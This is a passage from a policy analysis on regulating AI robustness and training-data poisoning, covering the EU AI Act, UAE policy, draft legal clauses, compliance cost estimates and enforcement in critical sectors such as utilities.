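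Comiter's model was PCI DSS, the security standard that the payment card industry imposes on shops and banks. It shows that a compliance programme can reach a huge number of firms but does not guarantee their security. Assessors certified the American retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, and within weeks criminals were stealing the details of about 40 million cards. Still, many shops would arguably have done even less without the standard.

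Comiter's programmes would mostly require decisions and preparation, while others want compulsory tests. Morshed and colleagues, who reviewed one-pixel attacks, propose a framework of robustness testing, incident disclosure and safety thresholds for each domain, with separate roles for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. The best argument for compulsory testing is that buyers can't see how robust a product is in normal use. An undefended image classifier usually looks slightly better than a robust one until someone attacks it, so without a test buyers will favour the weaker product.

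Thresholds are harder to defend than tests. If a law required a robust accuracy of 70% on photographs, a few of the best models would pass on CIFAR-10, but the average robust model on ImageNet would fall far short. A single threshold would therefore be either too low for one task or too high for the other. An unchanged model could also pass and later fail because researchers had found a better attack.

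Morshed and colleagues suggest domain-specific thresholds, which would allow for differences between tasks, but the scores would still depend on which attacks the testers used. Regulators could require the test without a pass mark and publish the results for several years before deciding whether to set one.

### Appropriate to what?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, but lets them choose the method. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), defends this approach with the industrial safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider keeps reducing a risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider shouldn't release the system.

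The principle works well for these defences. If an electricity company uses AI to monitor its grid, a second sensor on a critical line is cheap and doesn't make the monitor less accurate. Adversarial training might reduce accuracy by several percentage points in normal operation, and a provider could reasonably reject it if an attacker had no practical way to alter the inputs. But anyone can alter what a camera in a public street records, so adversarial training could be worth the lost accuracy there. A rule that named one method would require the same defence for both systems.

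The weakness is that two competent engineers can make this calculation and reach different answers. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) objects that Article 15 of the Act states goals without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds.

They argue that a robustness requirement must specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and under which disturbances.

Which errors matter most and which disturbances a system must withstand both depend on its use. A filter that selects videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it wrongly blocks many good ones. False alarms may be acceptable in a shoplifting detector if it catches most thieves. A single accuracy figure would not show which kind of error a system makes. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a self-driving car, which needs protection against deliberate attacks, with an epidemiologist's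 forecast of how a virus will spread, which may not.

Existing definitions don't help much. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international standard on robustness that Europe had adopted by late 2025 defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system could literally meet that definition. The standard also covers only neural networks and gives an overview of methods rather than a test to pass.

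Nolte and colleagues found further gaps in the legal text. The Act treats accidental errors as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, although an earlier EU law on cybersecurity covers both. If a load-forecasting model receives a temperature reading two degrees too low, the cause could be a faulty sensor or an intruder, and the provider may never find out which. The Act also regulates whole systems, while most researchers test models in isolation. A model that fails a test may still be part of a safe system if a person or a second sensor checks the result.

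Defenders of the European approach can answer that standards are supposed to fill these gaps. Tamponi and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that general standards will be specific enough. They propose common principles for everyone, more detailed standards for each domain, and a shared repository of tests that providers can add to as methods improve. This would make the meaning of "appropriate" more definite without writing it into law. But providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so someone else would have to decide which tests to accept.

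### Advice that outlived its evidence

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that AI security changes too quickly for fixed rules. The EU's 2024 legislation doesn't name indirect prompt injection, and its cybersecurity standard for AI is still unfinished. An agency can revise its advice in months, and buyers can change their contracts every year to require what their own systems need. They add that fixed rules may delay useful products. If a hospital has to wait a year for a better diagnostic tool to be certified, its patients go without it in the meantime, and no regulator counts that as a harm.

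Official advice on passwords shows how a hygiene rule can become outdated. For years, organisations made staff change their passwords regularly, often every 90 days. The reasoning was sensible, since a stolen password would stop working at the next change. NIST guidance from 2003 encouraged the practice.

Users adapted to mandatory password changes by changing one character. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 old university accounts for *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010) and found that someone who knew an earlier password could guess a later one within five tries for 17% of the accounts. In 2017 NIST reversed its advice and said organisations "should not" require regular changes without evidence of a compromise. In 2025 it changed "should not" to "shall not". PCI DSS, the card industry standard that Comiter took as a model, kept its 90-day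 rule until an older version expired in 2024. The newer version still offers the rule as one option for accounts protected only by a password.

The rule aged badly because it required people to change their passwords without requiring anyone to show that this kept intruders out. A duty to do adversarial training could age just as badly, with developers still training against small changes to every pixel long after attackers had switched to other methods.

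The history of the 90-day password rule is weaker evidence for voluntary guidance than it first seems. NIST's advice didn't bind private companies, but the practice lasted because auditors, customers and industry bodies copied it into checklists and contracts, and few of them had a reason to remove it. Guidance can therefore become as rigid as law without the review that a law might get. Some fixed rules also stay useful. Britain's ban on universal default passwords for consumer devices is as specific as the 90-day rule, but it forbids something that is nearly always dangerous instead of prescribing a routine.

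Voluntary guidance also tends to reach the organisations that need it least. Nolte and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, accepted that companies would usually want their products to work even without binding requirements, but argued that such requirements would make "substandard operators" improve. A weak system may also harm people who had no say in buying it, as when a utility saves money on testing and others bear part of the cost of a blackout.

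Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the head of cybersecurity for the government of the United Arab Emirates, said in June 2026 that organisations were rushing into AI without considering "the checklist that is there" (Khaleej Times, *Top UAE official warns against unsafe AI systems, calls for cyber 'hygiene'*, 2026). His concern is almost the opposite of the US government's concern about costly checklists. Both could be valid, since large contractors may face too many checklists while a small utility follows none.

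Procurement deals with part of this problem, because a contract binds the supplier even where no law does. It works best when the supplier needs the buyer's business. A defence ministry can demand access to training records, but a rural hospital probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Hospitals could agree on common terms and negotiate together, which would give them some of the ministry's bargaining power.

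### Minimum requirements in the Emirates

The UAE's policy combines several of these approaches. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* sets "minimum security requirements" for adopting AI. According to the official summary, these fall into six areas:

- governance, including supply-chain risks
- infrastructure and applications, including an inventory of AI systems and prompt patching
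- algorithms, including control over who can reach the training data
- operational safety, including human oversight of critical decisions
- adversarial attacks
- monitoring and incident response

The requirements on adversarial attacks include anticipating possible attacks, educating staff, testing and continuous monitoring. The summary doesn't mention adversarial training or a pass rate. As summarised, the policy is closest to the European approach, since an organisation has to run a process and choose its own defences. Its scope is wider, however, because the summary refers to AI adoption across the country and doesn't limit the requirements to a high-risk group. A load-forecasting model would presumably be included.

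"Requirements" may be too strong a word for some organisations. In October 2025 the FSRA, which regulates firms in Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, notified those firms of new and updated policies from the Cyber Security Council. In *Updates to the National Cyber Security Policies* (2025), it described following the policies as "not mandatory", but said firms should stay informed. The notice named several policies, including those on incident response and cloud security, but not the AI policy. Rules may be stricter elsewhere, because the UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cyber Security Governance Framework* relies on a lead authority in each sector to put national policies into practice.

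The Emirates are also setting up a national laboratory to test AI models, agents and applications. The Council announced it in May 2026 with the network equipment maker Cisco and the Abu Dhabi company Open Innovation AI. WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026) reports that the tests will cover robustness, prompt injection and the integrity of model parameters. Systems that pass will receive a national certification mark.

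The laboratory's tests could give a process-based policy evidence it would otherwise lack, but they would be hard to do at the expected scale. Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects the laboratory to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. At 100,000 a year, it would have to analyse about 270 a day, so most of the work would have to be automated. Automated attacks can adapt to the system being tested, but if the laboratory relied on a fixed set, developers would soon learn to pass it. A certified agent's behaviour may also change when its developer replaces the underlying model, so the certification would need an expiry date or a rule on when to retest.

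### Two draft clauses

The differences are easier to see in actual wording. A legislator who preferred to name a method might write:

*High-risk models shall undergo adversarial training.*

One who preferred a process with evidence might write:

*The provider shall show resistance to the attacks in its threat model, measured by an independent adaptive test.*

| System | Adversarial training clause | Adaptive test clause |
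|---|---|---|
| Pipe-pressure alarm with a fixed limit | Can't comply, because there is nothing to train | Can comply by adding a second sensor |
| Traffic-sign reader | Complies after training on a very weak attack | Has to resist stickers, if the threat model includes them |
| Load forecaster trained on tampered meter readings | Complies, and learns the false readings | Passes if the tester examines only live inputs |
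| Hospital assistant built on another company's model | Can't comply alone, because the provider can't retrain the model | Can comply by limiting what the assistant may do |
| Scan reader on a closed hospital network | Loses accuracy on real patients | Pays for a test of an attack that few people could carry out |

The clause on adversarial training has the advantage that an inspector can ask for the training code and see whether it contains an attack search. Adversarial training also works fairly well for some image classifiers.

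But the clause doesn't say how strong the attack should be. A developer could comply by training a sign reader to withstand changes of one step out of 255 in each colour value. Another could train a model against a fast single-step attack, and a more thorough attack might still defeat it every time. A third could train an assistant on a list of last year's malicious prompts. All three developers could be certified without their systems being noticeably safer. A minimum attack strength would rule out some of these cases, but the legislator would then be setting a number for systems as different as sign readers and fraud detectors.

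The clause would also wrongly burden many systems. Suppose a hospital's scan reader examines 10,000 scans a year and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, the average loss for robust models on CIFAR-10. It would make about 760 more mistakes a year even if nobody attacked it. The loss on medical images could be much smaller or larger, but the clause would require the training in either case. The clause also classifies models themselves as high-risk, whereas EU law mostly applies that label to systems according to their use. The same image model could sort holiday photographs in one product and inspect a gas pipeline in another.

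The clause on adaptive testing avoids most of these problems. It requires a result and lets a provider reach it with filters, backup sensors or limited permissions. Because the test is adaptive, a provider can't pass just by preparing for a fixed list of attacks.

The clause is weakest where it says "its threat model", because those words let the provider choose which attacks to consider. In the simple load model described earlier, every degree of error in the temperature shifts the forecast by 50 megawatts. A provider that assumed an attacker could alter the temperature by half a degree would report a worst-case error of 25 megawatts. A more honest provider that assumed three degrees would report 150 megawatts for the same model. The clause therefore favors providers that assume a weak attacker. A provider could also leave poisoning out of the threat model altogether.

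"Show resistance" is almost as loose. A lawyer could apply the phrase to any small drop in the attack success rate, even if the strongest attack still worked almost every time. The clause also doesn't specify how many attempts the tester should make, and a tester who depends on the provider for future work has a reason not to try too hard.

A better version would take some of these choices away from the provider:

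*The provider shall commission an independent adaptive test of the complete system. The test shall cover at least the attacks on the regulator's list for that sector, with the number of attempts stated there. The provider shall report how often the attacks succeeded and what harm they could cause, justify the remaining risk, and repeat the test after any significant change, including retraining.*

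The numbers in this version determine how hard the tester has to try, not how well the system has to score. A regulator could raise the number of attempts or add a new attack without asking the legislature to amend the law. A provider could ask to drop an irrelevant attack from the test, such as stickers for a system without a camera, if it gave a reason that the regulator could check.

The revised clause is still too demanding for some systems. A load model that uses only a utility's own signed data doesn't need the same test as an assistant that reads email from strangers. For the load model, the sector list could require only a short written analysis from the utility. Poisoning also needs a separate clause, because an independent test of live inputs won't find most backdoors.

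### Records are easier to require than detection rates

For training data, the corresponding choice is between requiring a detection rate and requiring records. A rule that sets a rate might read *the provider shall detect at least 95% of poisoned training data*. The argument for such a rule is that the public cares about the result, and well-organised records don't help if the data is still poisoned.

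Nobody could calculate the detection rate, because it is the number of poisoned items found divided by the number present, and the number present is unknown. A provider that found nothing might have clean data or a useless filter. A provider that removed 95 crude copies of the same document but missed 250 subtle poisoned items might believe it had met the target.

An inspector could measure a filter's detection rate by planting known poisoned documents, much as airport inspectors send fake weapons through scanners. If the filter caught 90 of 100 planted documents, its true detection rate for that kind of poison would probably be between 83% and 94%. A regulator could usefully require this test, but a developer would soon tune its filter to the kind of documents that inspectors plant. The result would also be weak evidence of how well the filter catches more fluent poison. A 95% target would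 mostly encourage providers to choose easy examples, and it would unfairly penalise a provider that tested itself on hard ones.

A record-keeping clause is much easier to apply:

*For each batch of training data, the provider shall record its source, its date of arrival, a hash taken on arrival, and every later change and the person who made it.*

An inspector can pick a batch, recompute the hash and check that it matches the log, without having to judge whether a text is malicious. Like the ban on default passwords, the clause rules out something that is nearly always bad, in this case data that someone can alter without leaving a trace.

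China's standards already contain parts of such a duty. Companies must have collection records for data they gather themselves. For data they buy, they need a contract and the seller's commitments on the data's source, quality and safety, and they must review the supporting material. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the company must treat the content it downloads from them as data it collected itself. This is a sensible rule for attacks in which someone buys an expired domain on the list, because the company can't just rely on the list's licence. However, the standards don't require hashes, so a collection record might not show that a file had changed.

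The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China also show how an assessor can audit records without reading a billion documents. The assessor examines at least 10% of a company's records on the safety of its sources and checks that the company rejected sources above the 5% limit. The 10% minimum applies to the assessor's effort, like the number of attempts in the revised testing clause.

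Some providers could satisfy the record-keeping clause without becoming safer. A utility could keep perfect records of false readings, and a data broker could sign any commitment the buyer asked for. A rule could therefore also require providers to run a few content checks that suit the data, and to report which checks they ran and what they found.

Records also help testers interpret robustness results. Tamponi and colleagues note that when a tester uses a weaker attack, poor-quality data can make an adversarially trained model look more robust than it is. A tester who knew that a provider had never checked its labels would have good reason to try a stronger attack.

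The clause would be hardest on organisations with old data. A hospital may have 20 years of usable scans that lack hashes or a complete history, and it can't create a trustworthy record retroactively. A strict rule would make it discard the scans, which could harm patients far more than the small risk of past tampering. A better rule would let the hospital take hashes now, mark the older scans as unverified and compare a sample with the original patient files.

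## What would the requirements cost?

Staff time accounts for most of the cost of data validation and adversarial training, and it is hard to estimate. A computer could hash 20 years of hospital scans in a few days, for example, but staff would need time to compare a sample with the original patient files. No government appears to have published a cost estimate for exactly these two safeguards. The closest evidence comes from the EU's AI Act and three American cybersecurity rules. For two of these four, the highest published estimate is more than five times the lowest.

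In the example below, a mid-sized utility with three AI systems would spend roughly €56,000 to €190,000 in the first year and €34,000 to €123,000 in each later year. Even a small loss of forecasting accuracy could add about €175,000 a year.

### What the provider pays and what every deployer pays

| Cost | Provider | Each deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training computation | Every time it trains the model | Nothing directly |
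| Lost accuracy | Perhaps some lost sales | For as long as it uses the model |
| Data records and checks | Training data | Live data, and any data used for fine-tuning |
| Testing | The product, after each significant change | Its own settings, permissions and data feeds |
| Outside assessment | Once per product, then periodic audits | Usually nothing, unless a rule covers deployers too |
| Staff | Engineers and compliance staff | People to run checks and investigate alarms |

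A provider can spread its costs over many customers. If it spends €100,000 testing a product that 50 utilities use, each utility's share is €2,000. If each utility had to commission the same test itself, they would pay €5 million in total. A deployer that trains its own model pays the costs in both columns.

Adversarial training can take about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is expensive mainly for large models. Suppose a load-forecasting model trains in ten minutes on a machine that rents for €2 an hour. Each run would cost about €3.70 instead of €0.33, an increase of about €175 a year with weekly retraining. For an image model that costs €1 million to train, the same 11-fold increase would add €10 million.

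### The 2021 estimate for the AI Act

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed European figures in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They listed the tasks the proposed law would create, estimated how many minutes each would take, and multiplied the time by an average wage of €32 an hour. They then added the cost of purchases such as security tests.

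For an AI system worth €170,000, they arrived at €29,277 a year, or about 17% of its value. Two parts of that total are close to the safeguards discussed here:

- Training data accounts for €2,763, or about 86 hours of work. This covers checking quality, disclosing provenance and correcting bias.
- Robustness and accuracy account for €10,733. This consists of €2,533 for 79 hours of work, €5,000 for outside security testing and €3,200 for a small share of a data scientist's time.

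The second figure is probably too low for a serious attempt at adversarial training. Renda and colleagues allow about 40 hours for all the robustness tasks, including tests with adversarial examples and any retraining that follows. They include no separate cost for computation and none for lost accuracy. They also budget €5,000 for outside attackers, but 30 hours at €200 an hour comes to €6,000. Companies they consulted thought the €32 wage was too low, but they kept it as an EU average.

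The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, soon used these figures to calculate that the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. It added that the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the team assumed to be 10% of the total. With both corrections, Renda and colleagues expected costs of about €1.5 billion in 2025, including conformity assessment.

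CEPS was right about the scope, because the law regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. The critics had a better case on quality management systems, a company's written procedures for controlling how it develops a product. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, included the cost of setting one up. Commission staff said this was misleading because most companies that make AI already have one. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer but is less likely to be true of a ten-person firm that sells forecasting software.

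Renda and colleagues estimated that a company of 100 people without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take one product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year. About a third of the initial sum pays for audits and reviews by an outside body. The final Act lets the provider of a grid monitor assess its own compliance, so on the same assumptions it would initially pay about €125,000 to €225,000.

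The estimates also leave out some indirect costs. Renda and colleagues did not estimate the cost of delayed sales. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that a total compliance cost doesn't show how much companies pass on to consumers or how heavily the rules burden small firms.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both the 17% figure and a cost of up to €400,000 for some systems. CEPS suggested in 2021 that the €400,000 came from adding the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. There is no record yet of what providers of high-risk systems spend to comply, because their duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

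### What American cybersecurity rules cost

Cost estimates for CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, vary widely depending on what they count. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) compares two official estimates for a small company that needs an outside assessment. The Pentagon puts the cost at about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor, while the Small Business Administration puts it at about $594,000.

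The Pentagon counted only the cost of the assessment and the preparation for it. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon reasoned contractors should already have paid for the security measures, because earlier rules required them. The SBA (2026) estimates the total cost at about $388,600 even for small firms that assess themselves, which suggests that most of that is for meeting the standard.

The Pentagon's reasoning is legally sound but gives a poor idea of what companies will spend. CSIS notes that in 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten had violated the standards. Such a company has to pay for the missing security as well as the assessment.

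There is a little evidence from price quotes. The head of a five-person company told Congress in November 2026 that preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk. That is nearly $40,000 per employee, although the witness was asking for relief and so had a reason to choose a striking example.

According to the US Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon estimated the whole scheme's annualised cost at about $4.0 billion or $4.2 billion, depending on the discount rate. The compulsory outside assessments are still on hold.

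The proposed update of the security rule for US health data is another large programme of ordinary cybersecurity. The government expected it to cost $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in all. ADA News' *Association expresses opposition to proposed HIPAA cybersecurity rule* quotes a coalition of healthcare groups that called this estimate "woefully inadequate". The coalition relied on its members' experience, which is relevant evidence, but those members would also have to pay for the changes. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that officials received nearly 5,000 comments and postponed final action by about a year. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the new date is only an estimate, and the rule could still change.

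Reporting incidents is much cheaper. CISA's proposed rules under CIRCIA, a 2022 law on incident reporting, would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA estimated in 2024 that the rules would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, which averages about $400 per organisation per year. Most organisations would have nothing to report in a typical year and would mainly need to read the rule and prepare for it. Data validation involves daily work, so CIRCIA is a poor guide to its cost.

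The CIRCIA rule isn't final either. It went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a law firm commentary in National Law Review, gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

### A utility with three AI systems

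A hypothetical utility has 300,000 customers and an average load of 400 megawatts. It trains its own load-forecasting model and buys two other systems, a grid monitor and an assistant that summarises weather bulletins. A rule requires it to keep data records, run suitable checks, write a threat model for each system and commission an independent test of each one every year.

The estimate below uses these assumptions:

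- The utility's own staff cost €60 an hour, nearly twice the wage that Renda and colleagues used.
- Independent testers cost €200 an hour, as in their study, and spend 30 to 100 hours on each system.
- Each supplier spends about €13,500 a year on data and robustness, the sum of the two figures in their study. It passes on all of it if the utility is its only customer, or about €2,000 if seven customers share it.
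- The utility already has ordinary cybersecurity in place.

| Item | Working | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First year only** | | | |
| Set up records and data checks | 200–600 hours | €12,000 | €36,000 |
| Write threat models and other documents | 40–120 hours for each of three systems | €7,200 | €21,600 |
| Strengthen the load model | 40–160 hours | €2,400 | €9,600 |
| **Every year** | | | |
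| Run checks and investigate alarms | 200–600 hours | €12,000 | €36,000 |
| Independent tests | Three tests of 30–100 hours | €18,000 | €60,000 |
| Higher prices from two suppliers | €2,000–13,500 each | €4,000 | €27,000 |
| **Total, first year** | | **€55,600** | **€190,200** |
| **Total, each later year** | | **€34,000** | **€123,000** |

The hours are assumptions, so the real cost could fall outside the range. A utility whose meter data is scattered over several old databases might spend far more than 600 hours on records. A utility that failed to meet basic security standards would have the same problem as the defence contractors, and the repairs could cost more than everything in the table combined.

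Lost accuracy matters most. If adversarial training raises the average forecast error by half a percentage point of load, or 2 megawatts, and each megawatt-hour of error costs the utility €10 in more expensive last-minute power, the loss over the 8,760 hours in a year would be about €175,000. That is more than the high estimate of €123,000 for a later year. An increase of a full percentage point would cost about €350,000. If the utility could choose its defence, it might do better with a backup forecast and an operator's approval when the two forecasts differ widely.

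The next most important assumption is how often the utility has to test. If it retrained the load model every month and had to commission an independent test each time, the 11 extra tests would add €66,000 to €220,000 a year. That extra cost is a serious drawback of a clause that treats every retraining as a significant change. A regulator could instead accept an automated test after routine retraining and require the full test once a year.

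### How much risk the spending would have to remove

Spread over five years, the costs in the table average about €38,000 to €136,000 a year. If a serious incident would cost L and the safeguards cost C a year, the spending breaks even when it reduces the yearly probability of an incident by

Δp = C / L

The losses here are also assumptions. The last column adds the half-point loss of forecasting accuracy.

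| Loss from one serious incident | Reduction needed | Reduction needed with lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 1.9–6.8 percentage points | 10.7–15.6 points |
| €10 million | 0.4–1.4 points | 2.1–3.1 points |
| €50 million | 0.08–0.27 points | 0.43–0.62 points |

If a serious incident would cost the utility €10 million, the safeguards would have to prevent one every 70 to 260 years to pay for themselves. If poisoned data and crafted inputs posed a yearly risk of only 0.3%, or about one incident every 330 years, even a perfect defence would not pay for itself. Nobody knows the true probability because so few attacks of this kind have been publicly confirmed.

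Data checks could recover much of their cost even if they never stopped an attack. If they caught enough faulty meters and wrong units to reduce the average forecast error by a tenth of a percentage point, the utility would save about €35,000 a year, nearly the full low-end cost of the checks. Adversarial training has no comparable everyday benefit for this model.

The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a blackout costs the region €50 million, of which the utility bears only €10 million, and the safeguards reduce the yearly probability of a blackout by 0.3 percentage points. The safeguards would be worthwhile for the region even at the highest cost in the table, but the utility would lose money on them even at the lowest. This difference is the best economic argument for a binding rule or a subsidy, and it applies mainly where a failure would harm many people outside the company.

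### Patching first, or AI safeguards first?

Some security specialists would spend the money on patching and access control instead. They can point to the more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). Attackers also get in through stolen credentials and unpatched software far more often than through any known use of poisoned data. The yearly cost in the example would pay for a security specialist working anywhere from a third of full time to full time. At a small water company with a single IT technician, the specialist could probably prevent more harm by replacing shared passwords and testing backups.

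However, the backlog is less serious than the number of vulnerabilities suggests. According to the same article, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be about 1,400 of the 100,000. No utility runs all the affected products either. A utility's main job is to find the dangerous flaws in the software it has and fix them quickly.

Supporters of AI-specific safeguards answer that a vendor can often fix a software flaw with a patch, while a poisoned model may need new data and retraining. The strength of this argument depends on the model. The utility can retrain its load model in minutes for a few euros if it knows which records to remove. It can't retrain the language model behind its assistant, and the supplier might have to spend millions to do so.

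Timing is a better reason to start some of the AI work early. Hashing data when it arrives costs almost nothing, but the utility can't go back and do it a year later. It can, however, postpone an independent test of the load model for a year without making the test harder or more expensive.

A utility with little money should therefore secure its accounts, patches and backups first, and start logging and hashing its data at the same time. Spending on access control for the data archive protects against both ordinary intruders and poisoning. Removing the assistant's permission to send messages is also cheap and can be done immediately. Independent tests can come next, starting with systems that read material from strangers. Adversarial training for the load model should come last, if at all.

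Abolishing a compliance duty doesn't necessarily free money for better security. After the Pentagon suspended outside assessments, about a fifth of the defence contractors that Redspin surveyed paused their spending on certification, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Overall cybersecurity spending stayed about the same. This evidence is weak because Redspin sells assessments and ran the survey soon after the suspension, but it gives no sign that contractors moved the money into patching.

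### Who might pay

Grants suit one-off costs such as setting up data records. CSIS reports that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have programmes that can help small manufacturers pay for CMMC. It also suggests ten-year federal loans that contractors could repay through their contract rates, with forgiveness for those that meet performance targets. Neither grants nor loans would help much with the yearly costs, which make up most of the utility's spending over five years.

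Suppliers to government can also include the cost in their prices. A defence contractor whose contract reimburses its costs may be able to charge for security directly, while one with a fixed price has to estimate the expense and include it in its next bid. A newcomer has to pay before it wins any work, which gives established contractors an advantage. Congress has told the Pentagon to identify funding mechanisms in its plan for AI security, according to AGORA, but has not specified which ones to use.

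Electricity and water companies often have regulated tariffs, so a regulator can let them recover approved costs from customers. In the example, the first year would cost each of the 300,000 customers between 19 and 63 cents. The same programme at a utility with 3,000 customers could cost up to €63 per customer, because a small utility needs nearly as many tests and documents as a large one. Regulators would have to check that the spending was necessary, since a company that can pass on every cost has little reason to look for a cheaper test. Hospitals that receive fixed payments for treatment may have no similar way to recover the money.

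Shared services would help small organisations most. MeriTalk reports that small defence contractors have proposed secure online environments where suppliers can work with sensitive information without each building a separate system. Utilities could similarly share a data-checking service or commission tests together. If 50 utilities used the same grid monitor and split the bill for a €20,000 test, each would pay €400. Each utility would still have to check its own data feeds and permissions, and a break-in at a shared service could affect all 50.

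## Could the rules be enforced in each critical sector?

In most critical sectors, regulators could enforce record-keeping requirements fairly soon, because their inspectors already read logs, contracts and test reports. Judging whether a model resists attack is much harder, and few regulators have staff who can do it. Of the five sectors, finance is the best prepared and water the least. The electricity sector has some of the strictest cybersecurity standards in the United States, but they probably don't cover ordinary load-forecasting models.

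### What an inspector would need

Suppose an inspector visits a utility that uses AI to monitor its grid. The inspector can compare the hashes of its meter readings with the log in minutes, but assessing a test report takes more judgement. The inspector needs to know which version of the model the testers attacked, what they could alter, how often they tried and what the utility has changed since. With access to the model, the inspector could also repeat part of the test.

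Power companies can keep much of this evidence with little effort. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, an article by the power-industry consultancy Ampyx Cyber, suggests recording the model's identifier and version date, the hash or signature of each software package, and the system's permissions before and after every change.

Good logs also allow a spot check. If the utility stores every input and output along with the model version, the inspector can feed an old input to the stored model and see whether it gives the same output. If it doesn't, either the log or the model isn't what the utility says it is. This works well for a forecasting model but less well for a language model, because developers usually build some randomness into its answers.

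Article 74 of the AI Act will give European authorities unusually broad access to high-risk systems, including their documentation and their training, validation and testing data. Authorities can also get the source code if their other checks prove insufficient. The Act requires governments to staff these authorities with people who understand AI, data and cybersecurity, but such people can usually earn more at the companies they would inspect.

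Operators often lack even simple evidence of compliance. Since April 2026, a reliability standard called CIP-003-9 has required American power companies to control suppliers' remote access to their less critical systems. *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (pv magazine USA, 2026) reports that most operators of renewable plants already had some controls, but many couldn't demonstrate them, and some couldn't say with confidence whether a supplier was connected at a given moment. Such an operator is unlikely to have a reliable history of its training data.

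### Most operators can't see the training data

If a law put the whole duty on deployers, utilities that buy their models would have to vouch for training data they have never seen. Most would probably ask the supplier about the data and file the answer.

The most detailed official advice on this problem is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. It advises operators to negotiate contracts under which suppliers:

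- explain which AI features a product contains and where its models run
- supply a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- follow the operator's policy on the use of its data
- let the operator switch AI features off.

A component list is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used model, every utility with a good list can check within minutes whether it is affected. Ordinary lists cover code but not training data, though CycloneDX, a common format, has had fields for models and datasets since 2023. Even a complete and truthful entry for a snapshot of the public web would not show whether the snapshot contained 250 poisoned documents.

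Suppliers can also sign an attestation, a formal statement about how they built the product. The wording matters because a supplier can honestly state which data sources it used, which checks it ran and what they found, but cannot honestly promise that none of its data is poisoned. A false attestation can be expensive when the buyer is the government. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims, which it denied, that it had misled US agencies about the cybersecurity of its products. A private hospital would have to sue under its contract, which few small hospitals could afford.

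The AI Act divides the burden between providers and suppliers more sensibly. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models. A firm that builds a grid monitor on a small open-source forecasting model may therefore have no supplier that is obliged to help it comply.

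Developers can reasonably decline to show every customer their training data, since it may contain trade secrets or personal information. An independent assessor could examine the data once, under a confidentiality agreement, and report the findings to all the buyers. Utilities that buy the same system, for example, would then not each have to send the developer the same questionnaire.

Attestations go out of date when the model changes. Ampyx Cyber warns that suppliers change model versions behind the same product name, often without the utility requesting it. An attestation should therefore name the model version it covers, and the contract should require notice before the supplier replaces that version.

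### Checks by the company or by an outsider

Under the AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. They will examine their quality systems and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and keep the documents for ten years.

Fines are supposed to keep providers honest when they assess their own systems. A provider that breaks the main rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small companies, each limit is the lower of the two amounts.

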